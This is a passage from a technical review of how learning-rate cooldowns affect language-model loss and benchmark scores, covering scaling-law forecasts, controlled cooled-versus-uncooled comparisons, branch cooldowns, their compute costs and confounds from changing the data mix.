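*Puro-2B* (2026), which describes a small model trained on consumer graphics cards, adapts the multi-power law to an effective learning rate for one group of weights. It tests the law on the held-out last fifth of each validation curve, an easier test than predicting the loss under a different schedule. *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (2026) proposes a simpler relation across model sizes and training lengths. If the peak learning rate shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps, the final loss is a linear function of that same quantity. This could help a developer extrapolate from short finished runs to longer ones, but it doesn't convert a mid-run loss into a cooled one.

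### Why raw checkpoints can still improve a forecast

In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) found that scaling-law fits were generally much more accurate when they included intermediate checkpoints than when they used only the ends of runs, although one would expect mid-run losses to make a fit worse if they are biased. They gathered loss records from 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws, mostly to predict the loss of the largest model in a family from its smaller relatives. They used Hoffmann's formula, in which loss depends only on the numbers of parameters and tokens. Only checkpoints from the very beginning of training made the fits worse. For some models, such as OPT and Pythia, leaving out the first 10 billion tokens cut the error from over 15 per cent to between 4 and 10 per cent.

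This is compatible with a real cooldown gap because the gap is smaller than the usual error in scaling-law predictions. Choshen and colleagues regard an error of 4 per cent as about the best a scaling law can typically achieve, partly because retraining the same model from a different random start has changed results by up to 3.5 per cent. The gap in the worked example is under 2 per cent of the loss. When errors are that large, adding many data points, which dilutes the effect of one unlucky run, helps more than removing a 2 per cent bias. Luo and colleagues measured far smaller random variation, and a developer working at that precision within a single well-controlled set-up would make a serious error by ignoring the schedule.

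The bias also matters little if it is the same for every run. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that generate text by gradually removing noise instead of predicting one token after another. Annealing lowered their loss by a nearly constant 2.45 per cent and left the best learning rate and batch size largely unchanged. A fitted curve keeps its shape if every loss is too high by the same factor. The paper concludes that researchers can safely estimate all scaling laws without annealing.

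That conclusion is too broad. Tissue and colleagues found that the drop in loss from annealing grew with both model size and the length of the cooldown. Porian and colleagues found that decay helped more at larger budgets. Outside language, *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for physics calculations, reports significantly worse scaling with a constant learning rate than with a cosine schedule.

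Mixing finished small runs with an unannealed checkpoint from a large one is riskier still, because the missing cooldown would appear in the fit as an effect of size. Choshen and colleagues assumed that the schedule's effect was negligible and suggest that later formulas account for it. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law research, found that only 29 of 51 papers reported which checkpoints went into their fits.

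### Loss curves that collapse onto one shape

A developer can also predict the end of a run without any formula for the learning rate. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained families of small models, each for roughly the number of tokens that made best use of its compute. Within a family, the learning rate followed the same path relative to the length of the run. They then rescaled each loss curve:

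rescaled loss = (loss at fraction x of the run − L₀) / (final loss − L₀)

where L₀ is the estimated loss that would remain however large the model and however long the training. For transformers of about 10 million to 80 million parameters, trained on image data and chess games, the rescaled curves fell almost exactly on top of one another. With a learning rate that decayed to zero, the match was closer still. Over as much as the last half of training, the rescaled curves of different models varied less than the loss of a single model varied between random seeds. This is possible because the rescaling divides each curve by its own final value, and a run that is unluckily high partway through tends to finish high too.

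The shared shape also lets us estimate a large model's final loss from its mid-run loss. Suppose small models are 1.3 times as far above L₀ halfway through training as they are at the end. A large model on the same relative schedule that is 0.65 above L₀ at its halfway point should then finish about 0.50 above it. This estimate accounts for the cooldown because the small models' curves already include its effect.

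A run in trouble departs from the shared curve, and this can happen before the raw loss looks wrong. In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues used a poor rule for setting the learning rate as models got wider. At small sizes, the final losses were almost identical to those under a good rule, but the rescaled curves no longer matched. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) applies the method to Celerity, a family of full language models. Departures from the shared curve let the developers pinpoint a numerical fault in a large run and repair it earlier. They also used the curve's predictable shape to stop unpromising runs early while tuning settings.

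The method needs a family of runs that share a design. Celerity's curves match because its developers fixed the number of tokens per parameter and chose optimiser settings to suit that ratio. The Llama 2 models were trained with varying numbers of tokens per parameter, and their curves do not match. A run whose curve departs from the others may therefore have a fault, or may only have been designed differently.

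### Calibration, data mix and benchmark scores

Someone who has only the loss curve from a constant learning rate cannot use Tissue's law to find the cooled loss. S₂ is zero throughout such a curve, so any value of C fits it equally well. The multi-power law has the same problem, because its last term is also zero until the learning rate first falls. Either law therefore needs at least one calibration run in which the learning rate falls.

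Borrowing the constant C from another project is risky. In Tissue's law with λ = 0.999, S₂ approaches 1,000 times the peak learning rate in a very long cooldown. Multiplying this by C gives the most that annealing can lower the loss. Across four of the set-ups that Tissue and colleagues fitted, this maximum ranges from about 0.07 for a mixture-of-experts model (which uses only some of its weights for each token) to 0.15 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Using C from the wrong set-up could therefore make the estimated drop in loss wrong by a factor of two.

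These laws also assume that the training data stay the same. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) adds Tissue's annealing area to a loss formula for models trained on both text and captioned images, and finds that the gain from annealing depends on the data mix. When text is scarce, the loss on text is much higher at a constant learning rate, but annealing recovers a substantial part of the deficit. On captions, the gain shrinks slightly as text becomes scarcer. A law fitted on one mix could therefore misestimate the gain from annealing on another, and many developers change the mix just as the cooldown begins. The paper also finds that annealing narrows the difference in loss between two ways of combining images with text, though this does not change its conclusion about the trade-off between them.

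All of these methods predict loss, so forecasting benchmark scores also requires estimating how those scores change with loss. Luo and colleagues' optimised schedule reached a lower loss than cosine and scored 2.17 points higher on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, but 0.06 points lower on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning.

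## Controlled comparisons of cooled and uncooled models

Researchers can measure what lowering the learning rate does to a model by training two copies on the same kind of text and lowering the rate for only one. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, using models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters trained on 350 billion and 500 billion tokens of educational web text, respectively. At each size, one copy kept the peak learning rate of 0.0003 to the end. For another, the rate followed the same schedule for about three-quarters of the run and then fell linearly to zero.

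The cooldown reduced the validation loss from 2.431 to 2.360 in the smaller model and from 2.119 to 2.005 in the larger one. The larger model's perplexity fell from 8.3 to 7.4. The cooled and uncooled copies of each model processed the same number of tokens, so these differences exclude the small gain that a cooled branch gets from training past the checkpoint.

Accuracy changed much less. The average over seven question-answering and common-sense tests rose from 58.0 to 58.5 per cent in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 66.3 to 67.1 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Before cooling, the larger model had a loss 0.312 lower than the smaller one and scored 8.3 points higher. If cooling had raised accuracy by as much per unit of loss, the larger model would have gained about 3 points instead of 0.8.

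Even that small gain depends on which cooled model we pick. Yano and colleagues also trained four 8-billion-parameter models with linear and cosine schedules. Each had a loss at least 0.115 lower than the constant-rate model but scored 1.0 to 1.5 points lower on the same tests. *Don't Pay Attention* (2025), which introduces a language model without the usual attention mechanism, reports a similar mismatch after 10 billion tokens. A cosine schedule gave a loss of 3.218 and a constant rate gave 3.308, but the constant-rate model did slightly better on benchmarks.

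Yano and colleagues repeated the comparison on a later stage of training with curated data, including mathematics. They pretrained new models on a different collection of text, then trained the constant-rate ones for another 150 billion or 225 billion tokens, with and without lowering the rate, on the same data in both cases. Cooling raised GSM8K from 20.4 to 21.1 in the smaller model and from 52.8 to 53.9 in the larger. In MiniCPM, better data during the cooldown added almost 15 points on the same test. When a released model's maths score jumps by ten points or more at the end of training, new data is therefore a more likely explanation than the learning rate.

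### Checkpoints against shorter finished runs

*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared mid-run checkpoints with models whose training was planned to end at the same token count. The models had a billion parameters and used a cosine schedule ending at a tenth of the peak learning rate. The checkpoints were taken at 20 billion and 40 billion tokens from a 160-billion-token run, and the comparison models were trained in full on 20 billion and 40 billion tokens.

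They first measured average accuracy on six cloze tests, in which the model chooses the most likely answer or ending. They then fine-tuned every model on 100,000 maths problems with worked solutions and tested it on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. Each model got either one attempt at each problem or 16 attempts, at least one of which had to be correct. All figures are percentages.

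| Model | Cloze tests | Level 1, one attempt | Level 1, 16 attempts | Level 2, one attempt | Level 2, 16 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoint at 20 billion tokens | 46.07 | 2.52 | 11.44 | 1.90 | 12.64 |
| Full run of 20 billion tokens | 46.43 | 2.75 | 17.85 | 3.36 | 15.10 |
| Checkpoint at 40 billion tokens | 49.06 | 1.37 | 9.38 | 2.68 | 8.72 |
| Full run of 40 billion tokens | 49.38 | 2.97 | 17.96 | 3.36 | 14.88 |

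On the cloze tests, the checkpoints scored only a third of a point lower than the full runs, while training on 40 billion tokens instead of 20 billion added about 3 points. The gap was much larger in maths, where the checkpoints solved between 16 and 48 per cent fewer problems with 16 attempts. The results for one attempt are less reliable because so few answers were right. Level 1 of the MATH test set has 437 problems, so scores of 2.75 and 2.52 per cent correspond to 12 and 11 problems solved.

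Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to the checkpoints' lack of learning rate decay and data repetition. Repetition is an unlikely cause because their settings specify a single pass over the data, and the corpus holds about 1.3 trillion tokens, far more than even the longest of these runs used.

The warmup is a better candidate for a second cause, since it took a tenth of every run. It lasted 16 billion tokens in the 160-billion-token run, ending only 4 billion tokens before the first checkpoint, but only 2 billion in the full 20-billion-token run. Even so, the checkpoints were not behind on the sum of learning rates, which measures progress along the river. By 20 billion tokens, the long run had done the equivalent of about 12 billion tokens at the peak rate, compared with 11 billion for the finished 20-billion-token run. At 40 billion tokens, the long run had done about 31 billion, compared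 with 22 billion for the finished run of that length. On the river-valley theory, the checkpoints were at least as far along the river as the finished models, so the missing cooldown is the most likely reason for their lower cloze scores.

The maths gap is harder to attribute because it appeared after fine-tuning, and Yano and colleagues found that uncooled models did better at that point. After fine-tuning on general instructions, their models trained at a constant learning rate beat those cooled to zero by 54.4 to 53.1 at 1 billion parameters and by 55.0 to 53.6 at 8 billion, averaged over tests of instruction-following, truthfulness and general knowledge. The cooled 8-billion-parameter model still did better on MMLU, by 43.7 to 42.7. But on the maths test GSM8K, the uncooled 8-billion-parameter model scored 54.7 and the cooled one 34.5 after both were trained on curated data and then fine-tuned.

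The two experiments may conflict because they set the fine-tuning learning rate differently. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned every model at 0.00001, while Yano and colleagues tried a range of rates for each model. After ordinary pretraining, the best rate for the uncooled models was 0.0003, while most of the cooled models did best at 0.0001. A single low rate could therefore put an uncooled checkpoint at a disadvantage. Yano and colleagues suggest that cooled models adapt less well because they sit where the loss surface curves more sharply, so fine-tuning steps disturb them more. Across their seven models with a billion parameters each, those with sharper curvature tended to score lower after fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.71). This is suggestive, but seven models is a very small sample.

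### Inside the cooldown

*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* describes a billion-parameter experiment in which the cooldown began at 80 billion tokens of a 100-billion-token run. MMLU and HellaSwag scores turned upward then, but scores on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, did not clearly improve. The paper gives these mid-run scores only as graphs. A second experiment, on 460 billion tokens, confirmed that finished cosine and cooled models score about the same. The cosine model averaged 48.03, and four cooldowns lasting 5 to 20 per cent of training averaged 47.84 to 47.98.

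The paper warns that lowering the learning rate all the way to zero can hurt benchmark scores, but it bases this warning on a drop of 0.38 points, which is too small to rely on. The researchers cut the large benchmarks to 1,000 questions, so the standard error is about 1.5 points for each score and about 0.5 for the average of eight scores. In the 460-billion-token experiment, the cosine run that ended at zero had the highest average.

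Yano and colleagues have nine pairs of models, including three trained on 2 trillion tokens. The models in each pair differ only in whether the learning rate ended at zero or at a tenth of its peak. Ending at zero lowered the loss in eight pairs and left it unchanged in the ninth. It raised average accuracy in five pairs, made no difference in one and lowered it in three, all of which used cosine schedules. In one of those three, accuracy fell by 2.4 points, and nearly all of that drop came from a single test of yes-or-no questions.

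How far the loss falls also depends on how the developer cools the model. Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, trained one 210-million-parameter model on 2.7 billion tokens and then cooled it in many different ways, ending at 3.4 billion. For each shape of cooldown they trained nine copies on the same data in different orders. They also trained reference models for almost twice as long, and split the average copy's excess loss over this reference into two parts:

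excess loss = [L(averaged model) − L(reference)] + [average L of the copies − L(averaged model)]

The averaged model's weights are the mean of the nine copies' weights. The first bracket, called bias, measures how much worse this averaged model is than the reference. The second, called variance, measures how much loss the individual copies add by ending up in different places. Cooldowns that keep the rate high for longer have low bias and high variance, because large steps explore further but settle less. Cooldowns that drop the rate early have high bias and low variance. The lowest totals came from the 1 − √x shape and from a linear cooldown that starts with an immediate cut to 70 per cent of the constant rate.

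Optimiser settings mattered about as much as the shape of the cooldown. Adam keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, and Dremov and colleagues varied how far back these averages reach. With longer averages, the worst shape gave almost the same perplexity as the best shape under the usual settings. Lengthening the average of squared gradients was especially helpful. Two groups could therefore cool the same checkpoint and correctly report different gaps.

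In this experiment, the cooldown also changed which training batches the model predicted best. Before the cooldown, the model predicted recently seen batches noticeably better than older ones. Afterwards, it did best on batches from the middle of the cooldown and less well on both earlier batches and the very last ones, which it saw when the learning rate was close to zero. An uncooled checkpoint's results may therefore be skewed towards the text it was trained on just before it was saved.

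It is still unclear what changes inside the network during the cooldown. Dremov and colleagues trained linear predictors on the output of every layer, at intervals of 1,000 steps, to predict the next token. The predictions improved across the layers during the cooldown, most in the final ones, but the researchers say the experiment led to no useful conclusions. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), stopping the decay at a higher learning rate consistently raised the loss, but two measures of how the model's internal representations are arranged did not reliably change with it. For now, neither approach provides a way to tell from a checkpoint's internals how much a cooldown would improve it.

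### The measured gaps side by side

The table compares each uncooled model with its cooled counterpart. For Yano and colleagues, the cooled model's learning rate fell linearly to zero at the end of that stage. For *Covenant-72B* (2026), which describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet by independent participants, the table compares checkpoints from just before and just after a final phase of 14.2 billion tokens.

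| Source | Parameters and tokens | Fall in loss | Average accuracy, uncooled → cooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yano and colleagues | 1 billion, 350 billion tokens | 0.071 | 58.0 → 58.5 |
| Yano and colleagues | 8 billion, 500 billion tokens | 0.114 | 66.3 → 67.1 |
| Yano and colleagues | 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | 0.048 | 60.7 → 62.2 |
| Yano and colleagues | 1 billion, new pretraining run plus 150 billion curated tokens | 0.062 | 42.1 → 42.2 |
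| Yano and colleagues | 8 billion, new pretraining run plus 225 billion curated tokens | 0.102 | 62.4 → 64.5 |
| Yano and colleagues | 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens plus 500 billion curated | 0.055 | 43.7 → 42.4 |
| Qi and colleagues | 1 billion, 20 billion tokens | not reported | 46.07 → 46.43 |
| Qi and colleagues | 1 billion, 40 billion tokens | not reported | 49.06 → 49.38 |
| *Don't Pay Attention* | 10 billion tokens | 0.090 | slightly lower when cooled |
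| *Covenant-72B* | 72 billion, 1.1 trillion tokens | not reported | 69.1 → 69.6 |
| *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* | 1 billion, 100 billion tokens | graph only | graph only |
| Dremov and colleagues | 210 million, 3.4 billion tokens | graph only | not measured |

The accuracy columns use different sets of tests, so only the change within a row is meaningful. The one clear fall, from 43.7 to 42.4, comes from a drop in GSM8K from 23.1 to 13.7. It may be a copying error, because the cooled model's listed scores are identical to those of a differently trained model on four of the five tests.

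The cooled models have a loss 0.05 to 0.11 lower in every case. Most of the accuracy gains are under a point, and no study in the table reports repeated pretraining runs that would show how much of these gains is due to chance.

### Which skills move

Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage, improved most consistently. Excluding the doubtful row, they rose by 0.6 to 3.8 points in all five of Yano and colleagues' pairs, probably because the test depends on the probabilities of whole stretches of ordinary text, which is close to what the loss measures. Scores on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, also rose every time, but by less. Changes on the harder science questions of ARC-Challenge ranged from a drop of 2.5 points to a gain of 4.8.

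The pattern was different in *Covenant-72B*, where MMLU rose from 62.5 to 67.1 while the other six tests changed by less than a point, and four of them, including HellaSwag, fell slightly. The final phase took up only about 1.3 per cent of training, less than the 2.5 per cent that was too short in MiniCPM. It was also partly meant to prepare the model for later training stages, so a change of data may account for some of the MMLU gain.

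Scores on specialised skills can change more, but in those cases the training data usually change too. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) reports that three search and recommendation metrics rose by 3, 7 and 22 per cent over a decay phase. The developers had also switched the recommendation data to the format used in fine-tuning, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the learning rate. Search scores had been getting worse late in the constant phase because the company had too little search data, so the latest checkpoint was not the best one to cool down from.

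No one appears to have published a comparison of programming, long multi-step tasks or dangerous capabilities in which only the learning rate differs. Developers and safety teams most often want to track these abilities, and multiple-choice results are a poor guide to them. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, one model was only a third of a point behind on cloze tests but far behind at maths when given 16 attempts.

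### Scale and ranking

In ordinary pretraining, the loss gap grew from 0.071 at 1 billion parameters to 0.114 at 8 billion, or from 2.9 to 5.4 per cent of the uncooled loss. On the curated data, it grew from 0.062 to 0.102. Both models had the same peak learning rate, but the larger one used bigger batches, which in theory should have shrunk its gap. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* fits a gain from annealing that grows with model size for text but does not depend on size for image captions. Tissue and colleagues also saw the drop in loss grow with model size. The evidence therefore suggests that the gap grows with size, at least for text, but the direct measurements cover only two sizes.

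The effect of longer training is less certain. The billion-parameter model's gap was 0.048 after 2 trillion tokens, smaller than the 0.071 after 350 billion. But the longer run also used batches four times as large, so the smaller gap could be due to the longer training, the larger batches, or both.

There seems to be no public comparison on unchanged data for models above 8 billion parameters. One reason is that cooling each checkpoint requires extra training. NVIDIA avoided this in *Nemotron 3 Super* by averaging the weights of recent checkpoints instead of running separate cooldowns to evaluate them.

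If cooling lowers loss more for larger models, it changes the difference in loss between models even when their ranking stays the same. The loss of Yano and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model was 0.312 lower than the smaller model's before cooling and 0.355 lower after it, so the uncooled losses understated its lead by about an eighth. Cooling can also narrow a lead, as it did for the two designs in the vision-language experiments.

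Many researchers rely on models ranking in the same order before and after a cooldown. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), a study of training on two languages when data are scarce, used a constant learning rate throughout. It says a cooldown would have lowered every loss but that the comparisons between its four methods are unaffected because they all share the schedule. As in *ZEMA*, this depends on a cooldown lowering the loss by about the same amount for every method, which the paper does not test by running cooldowns.

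In Yano and colleagues' experiments, the gap between cooled and uncooled models ranged from 0.048 to 0.114, a spread of almost 0.07. If two uncooled models differ in size, batch size or length of training, a lead smaller than that spread could disappear or reverse after cooling. A lead of 0.3, like the one between their two model sizes, is too large for cooling to reverse.

Rankings by benchmark score are less reliable. On the cloze tests, Qi and colleagues' checkpoints gave the right order, with 40 billion tokens ahead of 20 billion by 3 points, as in the full runs. With 16 attempts at the maths problems, scores fell between the 20-billion-token and 40-billion-token checkpoints, from 11.44 to 9.38 per cent on Level 1 and from 12.64 to 8.72 per cent on Level 2. A reader of those checkpoints would have concluded that more training was harming the model's mathematics, but the full runs scored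 almost the same at both lengths. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to test a set of competing models on the same benchmarks before and after each model's own cooldown, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

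## Cooled branches: testing a checkpoint by finishing its training

The most direct way to find out what a checkpoint would score after a cooldown is to run the cooldown on a copy. This needs no theory of the loss surface and no fitted formula, but the result depends on several choices, most importantly the text used to train the model during the cooldown.

### Running a branch

A branch starts from a full checkpoint. To continue exactly where the main run was, it needs the weights, Adam's running averages, and the main run's position in the training data.

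Outsiders often have only a checkpoint's weights, without the optimiser's saved state. *KletterMix* (2026), a study of German training text, therefore started a fresh optimiser on the published weights of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It raised the learning rate over 58 steps, which gives the optimiser's new averages time to build up, and then lowered it linearly to zero. Each branch took 12 billion tokens, or about 5,700 steps, on a single machine with eight GPUs.

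Liu and colleagues trained every branch of their 8-billion-parameter model for the same 100,000 steps, or about 210 billion tokens. That was 10 per cent of the first cooled model's total training tokens but only 3.3 per cent of the third's. The third branch was the actual end of that phase of training, so only the two earlier branches were extra training, equal to about 7 per cent of the phase.

Before the main run, they tried cooldowns of different lengths on a proxy model. The length mattered much more than whether the learning rate ended at zero or at the usual cosine floor. In runs of 500,000 steps (about 2 trillion tokens), longer cooldowns gave better results over the whole range they tried. Wen and colleagues found that length mattered less, with nearly the same final loss for cooldowns that took 8 to 12 per cent of the run.

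Wen and colleagues found that a cooldown can end with a higher loss if it starts just after one of the loss spikes that occasionally occur at a high learning rate. In a 0.1-billion-parameter model, such a cooldown ended with a validation loss 0.02 higher than one that avoided the spike, although the cooldown after the spike was also a little shorter. That is a large error when the gaps Yano and colleagues measured were between 0.05 and 0.11. Wen and colleagues advise waiting until the loss has settled or going back to a checkpoint from before the spike.

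### Going back or carrying on

After testing the cooled model, the developer can return to the uncooled checkpoint and continue the main run from there, as in ordinary WSD. The tokens used to train the branch then contribute nothing to the final model. Or the developer can raise the learning rate back to its peak and continue from the cooled model, which Wen and colleagues call WSD-S (the last S stands for "simplified").

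Each test run had to produce a finished model at 50 billion, 100 billion and 200 billion tokens. The learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak over the last 10 per cent of the tokens before each target. The losses at the targets were within 0.006 of those from separate cosine runs planned for each length. The three cosine runs need 350 billion tokens in total, while the single run needs 200 billion.

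Ordinary WSD needs 215 billion tokens for the same three targets because it discards the first two cooldowns. Resuming from the cooled model saves about 7 per cent of the compute, which is why it reached the slightly lower loss described earlier when Wen and colleagues gave both methods equal compute. Resuming this way also means developers don't have to release a separate uncooled checkpoint for others to train further.

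Long periods at a low learning rate seem harder to recover from. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, two cosine cycles in a row gave a final loss 0.04 higher than WSD-S did. Wen and colleagues also swapped the schedules for the second half of training. With either schedule in the second half, the model that had used WSD-S in the first half reached the lower loss. They suggest that training at a low rate for too long does some damage that doesn't show in the loss at the time.

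Marin, a project that documents its training runs in public, has tried this at a larger scale. It used WSD-S for the first 2.7 trillion tokens of an 8-billion-parameter model. Later it cooled the model over a trillion tokens, found it had more time on its hardware, and raised the learning rate tenfold over 2,000 steps. The team expected a large spike in the loss. The loss jumped, then settled slightly below its level before the cooldown. This shows that reheating can go smoothly, but Marin switched to a new data mix at the same time, so the run doesn't isolate the effect of reheating on the loss.

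Resuming from the uncooled checkpoint is better for tracking a run's progress, because the test then doesn't affect the main run and the run's checkpoints stay comparable with one another. Under WSD-S, every later checkpoint has been trained through the earlier cooldowns, including any special data they contained.

### What repeated tests cost

Suppose a developer is training a model on 10 trillion tokens and wants readings from cooled branches along the way. Processing a token takes about as much compute in a branch as in the main run, so the extra compute can be estimated from the number of extra tokens.

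| When the developer branches | Length of each cooldown | Extra tokens | Share of the main run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At 1, 2, 3, … 9 trillion tokens | 10% of the tokens so far | 4.5 trillion | 45% |
| At 1, 2, 4 and 8 trillion tokens | 10% of the tokens so far | 1.5 trillion | 15% |
| At 1, 2, 3, … 9 trillion tokens | 100 billion tokens | 0.9 trillion | 9% |

Nearly half of a large training budget is too much for most developers to use on measurement. Branching at each doubling uses far less of it, but in this example leaves a stretch of 4 trillion tokens without a reading. Fixed cooldowns keep all nine readings, but each cooldown's share of the tokens so far falls from 10 per cent at the first reading to 1.1 per cent at the last.

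WSD-S adds no tokens, but it slows the main run. If the river-valley theory is right, a linear cooldown moves the model only half as far along the river as the same number of tokens would at the full learning rate. Nine cooldowns of 100 billion tokens each would therefore lose progress worth about 450 billion tokens, or 4.5 per cent of the run.

Branches can also share part of their cooldown. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish model that fills in missing words, with two final versions that differ in context length. Both versions share the first 5,000 steps of a 9,810-step cooldown and then separate. The second version required only 4.3 per cent more training.

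If the cooldown gap is stable, a developer can measure it on a few checkpoints and apply it to the others. In *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, the nearly constant 2.45 per cent improvement also held for models of 3 billion and 10 billion parameters. A developer can also average saved checkpoints, which needs no further training. In *WSM* (2025), this closely matched real cooldowns at several points in a run.

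### Cooldowns that are too short

A short cooldown removes only part of the excess loss. The developer can't tell from that branch alone how much is left, but can estimate it roughly with the law of Tissue and colleagues. In the earlier example, with 20,000 steps at the peak rate, annealing can lower the loss by at most 0.082.

| Length of linear cooldown | Share of the 20,000 steps | Fall in loss from annealing |
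| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 steps | 2.5% | 0.018 |
| 2,000 steps | 10% | 0.047 |
| 4,000 steps | 20% | 0.062 |

The shortest of these cooldowns achieves about a fifth of the available gain, which fits MiniCPM's finding that 2.5 per cent was too short. But under the law, the gain depends on the number of cooldown steps, not their share of the run. With batches of 4 million tokens, a cooldown of 100 billion tokens takes 25,000 steps, enough for about 96 per cent of the gain whether the model has seen 1 trillion tokens or 9 trillion. The fixed-length cooldowns in the cost table would then be long enough, whereas MiniCPM's 10 per cent rule implies that the later ones would be far too short. The 96 per cent figure is probably optimistic, because the gain builds up more slowly in the multi-power law.

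Marin ran into this problem with its 8-billion-parameter model. For the first 200,000 steps, the team cooled the model for 1,000 steps out of every 10,000, and worried that the evaluation losses weren't improving much. By the end of this period, each cooldown amounted to only about 0.5 per cent of the 840 billion tokens the model had trained on. The team then doubled the length of both the cycle and the cooldown. Losses fell noticeably more on the evaluation texts most like the training data, so the shorter cooldowns had made the model's progress look smaller than it was.

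On some other texts, including posts from Reddit and Twitter, the longer cooldowns raised the loss. Marin traced this to formatting. Some of those texts always ended with a space, unlike the training data, and the better-cooled model gave that space a lower probability. A rising loss on one evaluation set is therefore weak evidence that a cooldown has failed.

Cooling further can cause new problems. Marin's first long cooldown stopped at a tenth of the peak learning rate, and fine-tuning the resulting model worked poorly. The team then lowered the rate by another factor of ten over about 100 billion tokens. Fine-tuning worked better after that, whereas Yano and colleagues found the opposite when they compared cooled and uncooled models. However, Marin's training loss slowly began to rise because the weights of the output layer were growing uncontrollably, which the team fixed by adding a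 small penalty to the loss. Anyone who had tested only the end of that branch could have mistaken a fault in the cooldown for a weakness in the checkpoint.

### When the data change as well

If better text comes in with the cooldown, a comparison with the raw score mixes the effect of that text with the effect of the lower learning rate. To separate them, the developer needs a control: another branch from the same checkpoint, with the same schedule and length, on the unchanged pretraining mix. Then

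total change = (unchanged-mix score − raw score) + (new-mix score − unchanged-mix score)

The first bracket is the cooldown gap, and the second is what the new text added.

The developers of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, ran this control on a 7-billion-parameter model after 4 trillion tokens. They cooled the checkpoint over 50 billion tokens, once on text from the pretraining mix and several times on other mixes. The last column below is for a mix of filtered web text, mathematics and instruction data.

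| Test | Before | Cooled on the unchanged mix | Cooled on the new mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice average | 69.6 | 74.0 | 75.7 |
| Average of tests with written answers | 63.2 | 64.5 | 70.2 |
| MMLU | 59.8 | 61.8 | 63.1 |
| A version of GSM8K | 28.5 | 27.0 | 46.5 |

The ordinary cooldown, with no new data, produced about 70 per cent of the rise on the multiple-choice tests. On the maths problems, it slightly lowered the score, and the entire gain came from the new text. Without this control, a reader might have attributed the maths gain to the lower learning rate.

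The 4.4-point rise on unchanged data is much larger than most of the rises in the controlled comparisons, even though a cosine schedule had already lowered the learning rate to less than a fifth of its peak. Benchmark gaps of around a point are therefore common, but they can be much larger.

Developers also use short cooldowns to judge data. They start each cooldown from the same checkpoint and vary the text, rather than varying the checkpoint as they would to track a run's progress. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta did this with an 8-billion-parameter model halfway through training. Meta lowered the learning rate linearly to zero over 40 billion tokens, with 30 per cent from the dataset being tested and 70 per cent from the usual mix.

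Meta also tested adding the training problems from GSM8K and MATH to the cooldown data. Scores on separate validation problems rose by 24.0 and 6.4 per cent respectively for the 8-billion-parameter model, but hardly at all for the 405-billion-parameter one. The effect of new data can therefore depend heavily on the model, so a correction measured on a small model may be badly wrong for a large one.

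Cooldown length also matters when judging data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes testing single sources with cooldowns of 5 to 10 billion tokens, then combining the promising sources in runs of 100 billion tokens. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) uses six lengths, from 2.1 billion to 75 billion tokens, and compares medical and mathematical text with a run that only replayed the old data.

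Marin's experiments show how much a control can change the conclusion. The team added sources considered high-quality, such as scientific papers and Wikipedia, to the training mix for short cooldowns of its 8-billion-parameter model. The loss on similar text improved, but none of these mixes beat the control, the unchanged pretraining mix, on benchmark tasks. The team suggests that such sources contain too few questions and answers of the kind found on the web. Most of the mixes beat the control only after the team added FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions. The best mix was 70 per cent ordinary pretraining text, 15 per cent FLAN and 15 per cent high-quality text. A mix with 30 per cent FLAN and no other new text did worse than the control.

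A later set of Marin runs, in *Different Data Ablations on Cooldown Annealing*, compared six data mixes for the cooldown, all starting from one checkpoint. The two best mixes, both containing science text rewritten as questions and answers, scored about two points above the control on MMLU's science subjects. The control had the lowest loss on one set of ordinary web pages, while the mix with FLAN had the lowest loss on Wikipedia text.

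Even that control changed the data slightly, because it used only web text from the DCLM collection, while the model's original mix also contained about 6 per cent code and 1 per cent mathematical and scientific text. In *#934 Phoenix Cooldown Mix Ablation*, Marin acknowledges that its earlier cooldown experiments had not carefully controlled for changing the data mid-run. It planned a new comparison that included the original web text and code.

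New data can also contain test questions. In *Medical Data Anneal*, Marin found a high overlap score, 0.195, for runs of ten words or word pieces shared between MMLU and one of the medical datasets it had added. The team thought contamination was the more likely explanation for the result and decided to repeat the experiment without that dataset. A control on the old mix would show that the new data had raised the test score, but finding out whether leaked questions caused the rise requires searching the data.

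### One checkpoint, two very different scores

Marin's 32-billion-parameter model shows the problem most clearly. Marin cooled the same checkpoint twice, with the same learning rate schedule and about 1.07 trillion tokens each time. The first attempt was called Bison. The second, Mantis, used different maths data, added some educational Python code partway through and shuffled the data more thoroughly.

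| Test | Bison | Mantis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag | 86.6 | 86.9 |
| MMLU | 72.9 | 74.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 29.3 | 42.7 |
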